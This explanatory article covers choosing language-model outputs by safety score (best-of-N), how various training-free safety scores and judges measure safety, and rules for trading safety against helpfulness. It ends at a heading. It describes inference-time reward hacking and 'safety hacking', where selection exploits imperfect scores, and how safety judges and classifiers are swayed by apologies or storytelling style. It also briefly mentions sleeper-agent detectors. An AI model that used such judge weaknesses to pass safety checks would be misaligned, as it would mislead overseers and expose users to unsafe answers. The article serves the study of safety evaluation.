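# Selecting language model outputs by a safety score, and the risk of overoptimising the score

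## What does it mean to select an output by a safety score?

Selecting an output by a safety score is a way to make a language model's answers safer without changing the model. A developer generates several answers to the same prompt, gives each a score that should be higher for safer answers, and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. This procedure is usually called best-of-N, where N is the number of answers generated. It belongs to a family of techniques that researchers call inference-time alignment. Inference means running a trained model, and alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend.

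The method works because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole answers, and two runs on the same prompt usually differ. A setting called the temperature controls how much they differ. The program divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so raising the temperature gives unlikely tokens a greater chance of being drawn.

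*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), the paper that introduced Google's chatbot Meena, lists ten replies that one model gave to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" One reply briefly says that the ocean is pretty and soothing. Another is a short life story that includes moving to Hawaii and studying marine biology. Replies can differ just as much in safety. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues note in *LaMDA* (2022) that language models learn from text containing both safe and unsafe examples. A model that has only learned to continue such text will sometimes produce unsafe replies. On many prompts, then, a model that gives a dangerous answer when sampled once will give a harmless one when sampled again.

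### Best-of-N, step by step

Suppose a user asks whether it is all right to take two different painkillers for a bad headache, and the developer has set N to four.

1. The reference model, which is the unchanged language model, produces four answers independently of one another. These are the candidates.
2. A scoring program computes a safety score for each candidate.
3. The program returns the candidate with the highest score and throws the other three away.

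The table illustrates this with invented answers and numbers. Only the first column of numbers affects the selection.

| Candidate | Safety score | Second judge's score | Pharmacists who call it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Sure, take as many as you need." | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0 of 10 |
| B. "I can't answer medical questions." | 0.88 | 0.93 | 10 of 10 |
| C. "It depends on the drugs. Compare the active ingredients and ask a pharmacist." | 0.91 | 0.90 | 10 of 10 |
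| D. "Your safety comes first! Always read the label. Two different brands are safe together." | 0.95 | 0.62 | 1 of 10 |

Best-of-four returns D. The answer sounds careful but is wrong, because two brands can contain the same drug, and someone who takes the full dose of each has taken a double dose. If the developer had stopped after three candidates, the procedure would have returned C.

For a prompt x and candidates y₁ to y_N, best-of-N returns the candidate with the largest score s(x, y). It does this however small the margin, and even if every candidate scores poorly.

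The effect of best-of-N on what the user sees can be calculated exactly. If an answer scores higher than a share u of the reference model's answers to the prompt, best-of-N makes it N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before, assuming that scores never tie and each individual answer is rare. This is a special case of a formula used in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026). With N = 4, an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely, and one at the very top becomes four times as likely. With N = 16, the middle answer keeps only about one two-thousandth of its original probability. Raising N therefore shifts the output further towards high-scoring answers, whether or not those answers are safe.

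### Criterion, metric and true safety

The safety score in the example is the selection criterion, the number used to choose among the candidates. The second judge supplies an evaluation metric, the number used afterwards to report how well the system did. The ten pharmacists' judgement stands in for true safety, which both numbers ought to measure. The pharmacists can be wrong too, but careful human judgement is usually the best approximation available.

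Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, make much the same distinction between a "proxy" reward, which a computer can calculate and a developer can therefore select by, and the "true" reward, which is often hidden. The distinction matters because the two can move in opposite directions. In the painkiller example, going from three candidates to four raises the winning safety score from 0.91 to 0.95, but the second judge's score for the winner falls from 0.90 to 0.62, and the pharmacists' approval falls from ten in ten to one in ten. A developer who used the safety score both to select outputs and to report results would wrongly report an improvement.

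The selection criterion for LaMDA, a family of dialogue models that Google described in 2022, was the model's own prediction of how human raters would label a reply for safety. For the evaluation metric, Thoppilan and colleagues had crowdworkers read replies to 1,458 conversational turns from dialogues in which people had tried to provoke bad behaviour. A reply counted as safe if, on each safety objective, at least two of three workers found no violation. This metric is sensible, but it does not fully capture true safety. The LaMDA team listed several gaps: the labels do not record how serious a violation is, they miss slow harms such as a user's growing dependence on the system, and the objectives reflect the society of the United States.

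GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems with an answer key, which Schweisthal and colleagues used to compare a selection score with actual correctness. They took three reference models and 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 problems, and selected among the answers with a ready-made reward model, a model trained to predict how good people would find an answer. As the number of answers to choose from, N, grew, the average score of the selected answer kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Because safety has no answer key, a developer who selects for it can see the score rise but has to pay people to judge whether the selected outputs are actually safer.

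### Why select after training

The main alternative to selection is to change the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers earn a higher predicted reward. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, object that this takes large amounts of labelled data, computing power and expert oversight, and that the developer must repeat it whenever a new law, social norm or use brings a new safety requirement. With selection, the developer changes the scoring rule, and the change applies from the next prompt.

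Selection also works on models that the developer does not own. Companies offer many of the leading models only through an interface (an API) that accepts a prompt and returns text. Customers cannot access the weights and often cannot see the token probabilities, but best-of-N needs only the text. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that wants to improve a third-party in-car assistant with feedback from its own users. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh have in mind small firms and public bodies that could never afford to retrain each new model.

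A further convenience is that scoring and choosing are separate steps. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh build their method around this separation: one layer estimates how helpful and how risky each candidate is, another picks a candidate under an explicit safety limit, and a developer can replace the first layer without redesigning the second. (Their score measures risk, so lower is better.)

One of their examples also shows why a safety score alone may not be enough. A user asks how to create a strong chemical reaction at home. One candidate describes a mixture that gives off a toxic gas, one is a refusal, and one suggests baking soda and vinegar. The last two are safe, so a score that measures only safety gives no reason to prefer the useful one.

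### What it costs and what it cannot do

Selecting from N candidates requires N generations and N scorings for every prompt. With N = 20, the developer pays for twenty answers and uses one. Because the score applies to whole answers, the user has to wait until the last candidate is complete. Generating the candidates in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce what the developer pays.

Scoring a reply can take much less compute than generating it. Thoppilan and colleagues used one model, LaMDA, to both generate and rate replies. The model had already processed the conversation and the reply before rating it, so each rating needed only a few extra tokens.

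Selection also cannot return an answer that the reference model never produced. If 30% of a model's answers to a prompt are safe, four draws have a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of including at least one safe answer, and sixteen draws have a more than 99% chance. If only one answer in ten thousand is safe, sixteen draws will include a safe one about 0.16% of the time, and no scoring rule can select a safe answer the rest of the time. The formula N × u^(N−1) never exceeds N, so best-of-16 can make a good answer at most sixteen times as likely as it was under the reference model. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh reduce the problem by adding a refusal to the pool, so that there is always a harmless option to select.

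Even when the pool contains a safe candidate, the score has to pick it out. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a check for a related technique, in which developers train a model on its own best-scoring answers. They run the same pipeline again with answers picked at random. If the scored version does no better than the random one, either the score or the pool of candidates gives no useful signal. The check applies directly to best-of-N and is easy to run.

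### From chatbots to reward models

Reranking is older than the current generation of models. In the years before 2020, researchers building dialogue systems generated several replies and reordered them, as one remedy for bland, generic output. The dialogue system Meena used a very simple version that its developers called sample-and-rank. It drew 20 replies at a temperature of 0.88 and kept the one that the model gave the highest probability. This ranking did not take safety into account, and a separate classifier removed potentially sensitive or toxic candidates.

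*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* describes tests in which crowdworkers judged whether the chatbot Meena's replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. Choosing each reply from 20 candidates instead of generating only one raised the average of the two measures by about ten percentage points. With 400 candidates, however, the replies made less sense than with 20. The paper treats this as a matter of tuning, but in hindsight it looks like an early case of overoptimising an imperfect score.

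Later in 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* replaced likelihood with a reward model's score. It sampled N summaries, scored them all and selected the best. The paper calls the result a mildly optimised policy "requiring no training", which is true of the language model, though the reward model had itself been trained.

*WebGPT* (2021) tested best-of-64 on a model with 175 billion parameters that had learned to answer questions using a web browser by imitating people. Human judges preferred the model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. Best-of-64 also did better than reinforcement learning against the same reward model. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that the reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-N, which may have made it harder for best-of-N to exploit.

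LaMDA made safety part of the selection. Thoppilan and colleagues collected 48,000 turns of dialogue with safety labels from crowdworkers and trained the model to predict them. At each turn, the system dropped candidate responses whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by quality. Safety had barely improved as the models grew larger, but it improved clearly with this method. The improvement can't be attributed to the filter alone, because the team also trained the model further on dialogue screened using the same safety and quality predictions.

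Best-of-N has stayed in wide use since. Sriraman and Block (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They prove that, under minimal conditions on the two models involved, best-of-N is optimal for win-rate (a measure based on pairwise comparisons between answers), provided it is properly tuned.

### Goodhart's law

The worry about pushing a score too far is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He was an adviser at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when his attempt to show that the demand for money was predictable failed in the monetary shocks of 1972 and 1973. In July 1975 he presented a paper on Britain's experience of monetary management at a conference in Sydney, in which he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The Reserve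 Bank of Australia, which published the paper, identifies it as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. The version most people know is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement*, a profile of Goodhart, traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities.

A safety score is useful because, among a model's ordinary answers, those with higher scores tend to be safer. Best-of-N can weaken this relationship, because the highest of many imperfect scores is likely to overstate the safety of its answer. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner tends to be a bidder who overestimated the value of the prize.

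## Which safety scores need no training, and how well do they measure safety?

A safety score is training-free if a developer can compute it without fitting any new parameters. It still relies on models that someone has already trained, and on someone's view of what counts as unsafe. That view may come from a model's earlier training, a policy written into a prompt, or labelled examples that the developer has to find. Training-free scores can therefore depend on very different sources, and some measure true safety much better than others.

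### Asking the model about its own answer

The simplest source of a score is the reference model itself. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh call this self-probing. For each candidate, a program gives the model the user's prompt, the candidate and a question: is this answer potentially harmful, or does it violate policy? The model doesn't write a reply. The program only reads off the probabilities that the model assigns to YES and NO as the next token. If y is the logarithm of the probability of YES, and n the logarithm of the probability of NO, the score is

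s = y − log(e^y + e^n)

This score is the logarithm of YES's share of the two probabilities combined, so it is never above zero. Because the question asks about harm, a score closer to zero means a riskier answer. A developer selecting purely for safety would take the candidate with the lowest score.

The normalisation matters because the model also gives some probability to other tokens, such as the first word of an explanation. Suppose the model gives YES 6% and NO 54% for one candidate. YES has a tenth of the combined 60%, so s = log 0.1 ≈ −2.30. For another candidate, the model gives YES 4%, NO 1% and other tokens the remaining 95%. YES has four fifths of the combined 5%, so s = log 0.8 ≈ −0.22. The second candidate is therefore much riskier by the normalised score, even though its raw probability of YES is lower.

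Self-probing needs token probabilities but no labelled examples. If an interface doesn't provide those probabilities, a developer could ask the question many times and count the YES answers, which takes more computation. Self-probing also depends on the model having learned a workable idea of harm. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh cite evidence that models can often spot a problem in an answer more reliably than they can write a good answer. They also cite evidence that self-evaluation is noisy, and they treat the score as a noisy sensor. They found the score poorly calibrated on their smallest model, a one-billion-parameter Llama.

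The self-probe agreed with human labels on 70.5% of the answers in SORRY-Bench, a collection of 440 unsafe requests with 16 stored answers to each. About 30% of the answers are unsafe, so a program that called every answer safe would have agreed with the labels 69.6% of the time. Such a program would be useless for selection, since all its candidates would tie. The 70.5% agreement is therefore very weak evidence that the probe works, though agreement depends on where the line between safe and unsafe is drawn, and a score can rank answers well even if that line is badly placed.

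### Prompting another model as a judge

A developer can instead ask a separate language model to judge the safety of a candidate output. The prompt contains the user's request, the candidate and a definition of harm, and the judge returns a verdict, a grade or a choice between two answers. This method works through any text interface, but it requires a written safety policy and a judge that follows it.

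Safety judges mostly keep to the boundary they learned in training, even when the prompt states a different policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, three of them built specifically for safety. The tests changed the stated policy, for example by declaring sexual content acceptable, and counted how many verdicts changed. The judges made better use of new facts. When the prompt explained slang or events more recent than their training data, their average F1 score rose by 0.06. (F1 combines the share of unsafe items that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) In the main experiments the judges rated users' requests, but Alloula and colleagues report consistent results for answers. These results weaken one of the attractions of selection, the ease of changing the safety rule, because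 a new rule has no effect if the judge ignores it.

Small changes in the wording of a judge prompt, however, can have a large effect on the verdicts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) used 12 prompts with the same definition of harm to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the prompt, it labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful. Most of the variation came from surface phrasing. Prompts that introduced the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" produced more harmful verdicts than those that introduced it as an "expert in AI safety assessment", although other words differed too. Zhang had no human labels for these answers, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate.

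How much the wording of a judge's prompt matters for best-of-N depends on the kind of score. If a new wording makes the judge stricter by the same amount on every candidate, the ranking doesn't change, so the same candidate wins. With yes-or-no verdicts, a stricter wording changes which candidates tie for first place. The effect of wording also varied by topic in Zhang's data, where the rate of harmful verdicts moved by up to 39.6 percentage points for copyright and not at all for harassment.

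Judges also apply different standards of safety. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that several judges gave fairly similar ratings to answers about violence, but that Claude Haiku rated most answers on regulated subjects unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. In the previous section's painkiller example, a judge applying that standard would probably rank the flat refusal first.

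High agreement between two judges, or between a judge and people, can be misleading when both call most answers safe, because they would often agree by chance. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges gave the same verdict on unsafe compliance for 95.2% of answers. Both called the great majority of answers safe, so chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly 85%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement.

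### Measuring similarity to known safe answers

A score based on embeddings takes even less computation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar content lie in similar directions from the origin. A developer embeds some answers known to be safe and averages the results into a "safe prototype". Each candidate's score is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the prototype. The method is appealing because it seems to need only safe examples, and unsafe ones can be sensitive or expensive to collect.

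*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) audited this score and found that it hardly works. A detector for sleeper agents, models that misbehave when given a hidden trigger, had already used the same rule. The triggered answers in that setting were about different subjects from the safe ones, which made them easy to tell apart. Telling safe answers from unsafe ones is harder in best-of-N, because all the candidates answer the same prompt.

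#### Why safe examples alone cannot fix the direction

Kadadekar proves that safe examples do not determine whether safe answers will score higher than unsafe ones. If every embedding is scaled to length 1 and scored along the direction of the prototype, the average score of safe answers is the length of their mean embedding. The average score of unsafe answers depends on where their embeddings lie, and safe examples carry no information about that.

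Suppose 60% of unsafe answers point exactly along e and 40% point exactly the opposite way. Their average score is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.2, which is 0.4 below the safe answers' average of 0.6. If instead 95% point along e and 5% the opposite way, the unsafe average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which is 0.3 above the safe average. The safe examples are the same in both cases, so the developer can't use them to tell which case is real, however many there are.

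The developer can fix this by also averaging some unsafe answers and subtracting their mean from the safe mean. If the two means differ, safe answers score higher on average along the resulting direction. The developer can only learn how well the score separates individual answers by testing it on data.

#### What the audit measured

Kadadekar used three collections of answers. People had labelled BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and a jury of language models had labelled the part of Aegis 2.0 used in the audit. The embeddings came from four existing models, used without adjustment: two made for comparing sentences and two small Qwen language models. Kadadekar kept all answers to a given prompt together, either in the data for computing the means or in the test data.

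For the human-labelled collections, the test also compared safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts. This mattered because, on the full collections, a score computed from the prompt alone could predict the safety of the answer fairly well, since dangerous questions more often get unsafe answers. Such a score is useless for best-of-N, where every candidate answers the same prompt.

The audit reports results as area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three safe answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unsafe answers score 0.7 and 0.2. The safe answer scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. A score that ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one has an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives about 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the score tends to rank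 unsafe answers above safe ones.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe prototype | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Answer length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe mean minus unsafe mean | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Trained linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

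Across the four embedding models, similarity to the safe prototype had an AUC between 0.457 and 0.545 on the human-labelled data, which is close to chance. With unsafe examples for comparison, the same embeddings reached 0.588 to 0.738, so they contained information about safety that this similarity alone did not capture.

Answer length did about as well as the prototype on BeaverTails and better on the other two collections, though labels were still needed to decide whether longer or shorter answers counted as safer. A score based on twelve surface features, such as punctuation and list formatting, beat the prototype on all three. A developer who finds that an embedding score has an AUC of 0.54 should therefore check whether answer length in characters does as well.

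On Aegis the prototype score was inverted. With all four embedding models, unsafe answers tended to be more similar to the average safe answer than safe answers were. This is partly because the safe and unsafe means pointed in nearly the same direction, and the unsafe mean often lay further along it. Flipping the sign of the score would help on Aegis but hurt on BeaverTails, and a developer without unsafe examples could not know whether to flip it. Aegis is weaker evidence than the other two collections, because its labels come from models and its safe and unsafe answers were not matched by prompt.

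One of Kadadekar's tests is a case of best-of-two selection. It uses 1,743 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt. With one of the sentence-embedding models, selecting by the prototype picked the safe answer in 48.3% of pairs, and selecting by the difference between the means picked it in 73.1%.

Even the better score is a poor filter, because it rejects most safe answers when set to block most unsafe ones. Kadadekar set a threshold on separate data so that about 5% of unsafe answers would pass. With the same embedding model, the difference between the means then accepted 17.0% of the safe answers in PKU-SafeRLHF and 24.5% in Aegis, compared with 6.1% and 1.9% for the prototype. On BeaverTails, both accepted about 8%.

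Subtracting the mean of a large unlabelled mixture is meant to avoid the need to label unsafe answers. In theory this gives the right direction, but the strength of the signal is proportional to the share of unsafe answers in the mixture. The method recovered much of the benefit when that share was between 29% and 57%, but at 5%, AUC fell to between 0.460 and 0.563. Using between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe answers, depending on the collection, worked more reliably, so the more reliable option still requires labelling, though a fairly modest amount.

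The audit covers English answers and one rule, cosine similarity to a single mean. It doesn't rule out methods that model the full distribution of safe answers, or embeddings made for safety.

### Reading the model's internal activations

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites these numbers as a much longer list in which only a few entries are nonzero. Researchers hope each entry, called a feature, will correspond to one recognisable concept.

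In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a risk score from such features. They started with answers labelled safe or unsafe and recorded each feature's peak response in each one. A feature's weight is its average peak response on unsafe answers minus its average on safe answers, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. If a feature averages 2.0 on unsafe answers and 0.4 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3, its weight is 1.6 / 0.8 = 2. They kept the features with the highest weights, typically 32. The risk score at each new token is the sum of these features' responses, each multiplied by its weight. The aim is to stop a dangerous answer while the model is still writing it. A developer could also rank finished answers by the highest risk score each one reaches.

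Fang and colleagues call the method training-free, and it avoids the expensive step of labelling individual tokens. But it needs labelled answers, access to the model's internals and a trained autoencoder. The paper describes reusing public autoencoders, but for the main experiments the team trained one on Qwen3Guard, an existing safety classifier. The 32 weights and the average in the safe prototype are also estimated from labelled data. "Training-free" often means only that nobody used gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's weights, to produce the final score.

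Over three collections of answers, the method's average F1 (out of 100) was 84.3, compared with 77.7 for Qwen3Guard, the classifier from which the features came. The lead comes entirely from SafeRLHF, where the scores were 88.8 and 63.2. Qwen3Guard did better by two to four points on BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0. Fang and colleagues drew their labelled examples from the training portions of existing safety datasets. If SafeRLHF was among them, the features may partly reflect that dataset's labelling conventions.

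*Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* (Du, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of internal information but requires training. It feeds the reference model's activations for the prompt and for each candidate into a small network with fewer than five million parameters, which learns to score safe candidates higher than unsafe ones.

On each of three benchmarks, the ranker picked a safe answer over a harmful one 88% to 90% of the time, averaged over three reference models. A GPT-2 reward model did so 45% to 62% of the time. But Du and colleagues had filtered both the training and test answers by keyword. Safe answers had to contain words such as "Sorry" or "unable", and harmful ones words such as "sure" or "certainly". The ranker may therefore have learned to recognise the wording of a refusal. Keywords are also a poor guide to harm. The keyword detector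 in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, for example, missed most of the unsafe answers.

When Du and colleagues had the ranker choose among answers that the models produced in actual use, the gains were smaller. Average accuracy over two reference models rose from 68% to 73% on HarmBench, from 65% to 77% on SORRY-Bench and from 25% to 39% on JailbreakBench, compared with taking the model's most likely answer. For the Qwen model on HarmBench, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The 39% on JailbreakBench is far below the 90% that the ranker reached on filtered pairs from the same benchmark.

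### Using a ready-made classifier

A developer can also download a model that someone else has trained to recognise unsafe text. A well-known example is Meta's Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a risk score. The developer doesn't have to train anything, but the score depends on the harm categories and training examples that Meta chose.

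The accuracy of these classifiers depends heavily on the kind of text they classify. Fang and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of 98.8 on plainly dangerous user requests, but only 67.3 on model answers from BeaverTails, 64.8 on those from Aegis 2.0 and 44.1 on those from SafeRLHF. Best-of-N has to compare answers, so the F1 on user requests is of little use for choosing a selection score.

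On the SORRY-Bench answers, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh found that Llama Guard agreed with people 75.1% of the time, somewhat more often than the self-probe did. It missed 903 of the 2,139 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 852 of the 4,901 safe ones. Keeping only the answers it classified as safe would cut the share of unsafe answers from 30% to 18%.

### What sways safety judges apart from safety

Safe answers often have a recognisable style. Models tend to apologise when they refuse, for instance, so a judge can do fairly well by looking for apologies. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested how far judges rely on such surface features (called "artefacts" in the paper). It used 11 language models from five families, all released in 2024 or earlier, and 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation.

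In one test, the judge compared an answer with a copy to which the researchers had added an apology. For example, one answer is a set of tweets asserting that the chemtrail conspiracy theory is true, and the altered copy apologises and claims that a chatbot cannot respond before giving the same tweets. The two are equally unsafe, so the right verdict is a tie. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the copy with the apology. The bias, measured as the altered copy's share of wins minus its share of losses, was 97% for GPT-4 Turbo. Command R favoured the original, with a bias of −49%, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

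Comparing an answer with its own copy is artificial, so Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also had the judges compare answers from two models, then added the apology to all of one model's answers. For five of the judges, this raised that model's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points. The order in which the judge saw the answers could shift results by up to 29 points, but a developer can avoid this by having the judge score each candidate separately. Longer wording and a friendly closing offer of help had little effect in this second test, and invented citations tended to count slightly against an answer.

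Judges are usually checked by how often they agree with people, and the 11 judges here did so 62% to 71% of the time. This check did not reveal which judges were easily swayed by apologies. Command R Plus was the least affected by them but had one of the two lowest agreement rates, at 62%, while GPT-4 Turbo was the most affected and had a higher rate, at 67%. If most safe answers in the human-labelled data contain an apology, a judge that merely favours apologies will agree with people often.

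Combining judges helped somewhat. A jury of three models, chosen partly for their opposing biases, agreed with people 70% of the time and was much less sensitive to artefacts than most single judges. Apologies and the order of the answers still affected its judgements.

Models built specifically for safety have similar weaknesses. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote answers in different styles. A storytelling style had almost no effect on people's judgements, but it raised the share of unsafe answers that three ready-made classifiers missed, by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. Llama Guard became slightly more cautious, and bullet points made all four slightly more accurate.

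A judge can score outputs wrongly even when nobody is trying to fool it. Candidates for the same prompt differ in tone and format, and one may apologise and then give the dangerous information anyway. If the apology raises its safety score, best-of-N will tend to select that candidate over an equally unsafe one that doesn't apologise, and sometimes over a safe one.

### Why good average accuracy does not make the top candidate safe

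A safety score's average accuracy on a benchmark may hide weaknesses that matter for the prompts at hand. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of judges on Chinese answers, found that overall figures combined quite different blind spots, and that some judges relied on the apparent format of the task rather than on what the answer said. A score may also be less accurate on another model's answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that many judges with good validation results came close to random guessing on some models in adversarial tests.

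Even an average measured on the right prompts and the right model can mislead, because best-of-N returns only one candidate. A plain refusal is easy to recognise and a selector needs to find only one, so the average can understate how well it selects. Llama Guard agreed with people on only 75.1% of the SORRY-Bench answers, but by one of Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's two measures, the answer it rated safest was safe for 436 of the 440 requests.

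The average can also be too optimistic. Suppose a model produces 100 candidates for a prompt, and ten of them are unsafe. The score ranks nine of the unsafe candidates at the bottom, but it ranks the tenth first because it sounds careful, so best-of-100 returns an unsafe answer. Of the 900 possible pairs of a safe and an unsafe candidate, the score still ranks 810 correctly. Its AUC is therefore 0.90, higher than any figure in Kadadekar's audit.

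## How should the score be turned into a choice?

A developer needs a rule for choosing an answer based on the safety scores. Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score, but a developer who also cares about helpfulness may prefer to set a minimum safety score, trade safety against helpfulness, or choose at random while limiting the average risk. These rules can return different answers from the same candidates and scores.

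### Comparing the rules on one set of candidates

Suppose a user asks for the strongest way to clear a blocked drain. The table lists four candidate responses with invented scores. Risk is one minus the safety score.

| Candidate | Safety score | Risk | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "I can't help with that." | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| B. "Use a plunger. If that fails, call a plumber." | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
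| C. "Use one shop-bought drain cleaner and follow the label exactly." | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| D. "Pour in two different drain cleaners together for extra strength." | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

The next table shows what each rule returns.

| Rule | Setting | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| Highest safety score | none | A |
| Filter by safety, then most helpful | safety at least 0.9 | B |
| Filter by safety, then most helpful | safety at least 0.8 | C |
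| Helpfulness minus λ × risk | λ = 5 | B |
| Helpfulness minus λ × risk | λ = 1 | C |
| Helpfulness minus λ × risk | λ = 0.2 | D |
| Random mixture with a risk budget | average risk at most 0.10 | B or C, with equal chance |
| Random mixture with a risk budget | average risk at most 0.26 | C (80%) or D (20%) |

Selecting by safety alone returns the refusal, which tells the user nothing about drains. Constrained best-of-N, the filter rule, can return a useful answer. But once a candidate has passed the filter, its risk no longer affects the choice, so an unsafe answer that the filter misjudges can be selected for its helpfulness. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) calls this failure *safety hacking*.

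The weighted sum, also called a Lagrangian penalty, uses λ to set how much helpfulness offsets one unit of risk. With these numbers, D is selected if λ is below 0.36, C if it is between 0.36 and 3, B if it is between 3 and 12.5, and A if it is higher. The choice of λ therefore determines the answer, and the developer can't work out the right λ from the scores.

Under the mixture rule, a program looks for the answer probabilities that give the highest average helpfulness while keeping the average risk within a budget, then draws an answer at random using those probabilities. With the looser budget in the table, the program can return the dangerous answer D one time in five, because C's lower risk brings the average down. A filter set at 0.8 would never return D.

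Adding a fixed refusal to the pool helps some rules more than others. If every sampled answer resembled D, the highest-safety rule would return one of them, and a filter would have nothing to return. If refusal A were always in the pool, both rules would return it. The weighted sum with λ = 1 would still return D, because D scores 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 and the refusal scores −0.01.

The rules also depend on different properties of the score. Picking the safest answer only requires the score to rank the candidates for each prompt correctly. A filter requires a score of 0.9 to mean much the same on every prompt. The weighted sum and the mixture depend on the size of the gaps between scores. If the developer replaced each risk in the table with its logarithm, the order of the candidates would stay the same, but the weighted sum with λ = 1 would return A instead of C.

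### Safety Game: a risk budget relative to a refusal

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh use the mixture rule in their method, Safety Game. They describe the problem as a game because the model has no way to determine whether a user means well. The program must set its probabilities before chance decides whether helpfulness or risk will count. They also borrow a principle from research on games with hidden information: a player who changes strategy to exploit an opponent should not become easier to exploit than before. In Safety Game, the old strategy is a fixed refusal, and the method measures every other answer against it.

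For each prompt, the method works as follows.

1. The developer adds the refusal to the pool of candidates.
2. The model scores each candidate i for helpfulness, hᵢ, and risk, sᵢ, using YES-or-NO self-probes like the one in the previous section. It scores the refusal in the same way, which gives h₀ and s₀.
3. A program computes two margins for each candidate: the extra helpfulness Mᵢ = hᵢ − h₀ and the extra risk Δᵢ = sᵢ − s₀. Both margins are zero for the refusal.
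4. The program finds the probabilities πᵢ that make Σ πᵢMᵢ as large as possible while keeping Σ πᵢΔᵢ at or below a budget T.
5. It draws one answer using those probabilities, or returns the most probable answer if the developer wants the same result every time. If no mixture meets the budget, it returns the refusal.

Both sums are linear in the probabilities, so step 4 is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. With a single budget, an optimal mixture never needs more than two answers. In the drain example, with A as the refusal, B has an extra risk of 0.04 and C has an extra risk of 0.14. With a budget of 0.09, B and C each get a probability of one half.

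#### The guarantee

The method comes with a guarantee for imperfect risk scores. If no risk score is off by more than ε, then a margin, which is the difference between two scores, is off by at most 2ε. So if the program enforces the tighter budget T − 2ε on the estimated margins, the true extra risk of the mixture is at most T.

In the drain example, an ε of 0.02 lowers the budget from 0.09 to 0.05, and the mixture becomes 90% B and 10% C. If ε is 0.05, the budget falls to −0.01, which no mixture can meet, so the user gets the refusal. Noisy scores therefore make the system less helpful even when all the candidates are harmless.

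ε is hard to know because it has to cover the worst error on any candidate. If even one confident, dangerous answer is scored as safe, the error can be almost as large as the score's whole range. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest estimating ε as a high percentile of the errors found through repeated probes, paraphrased questions or human judgements. With such an estimate, the guarantee is probable at best.

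#### Averaging logarithms

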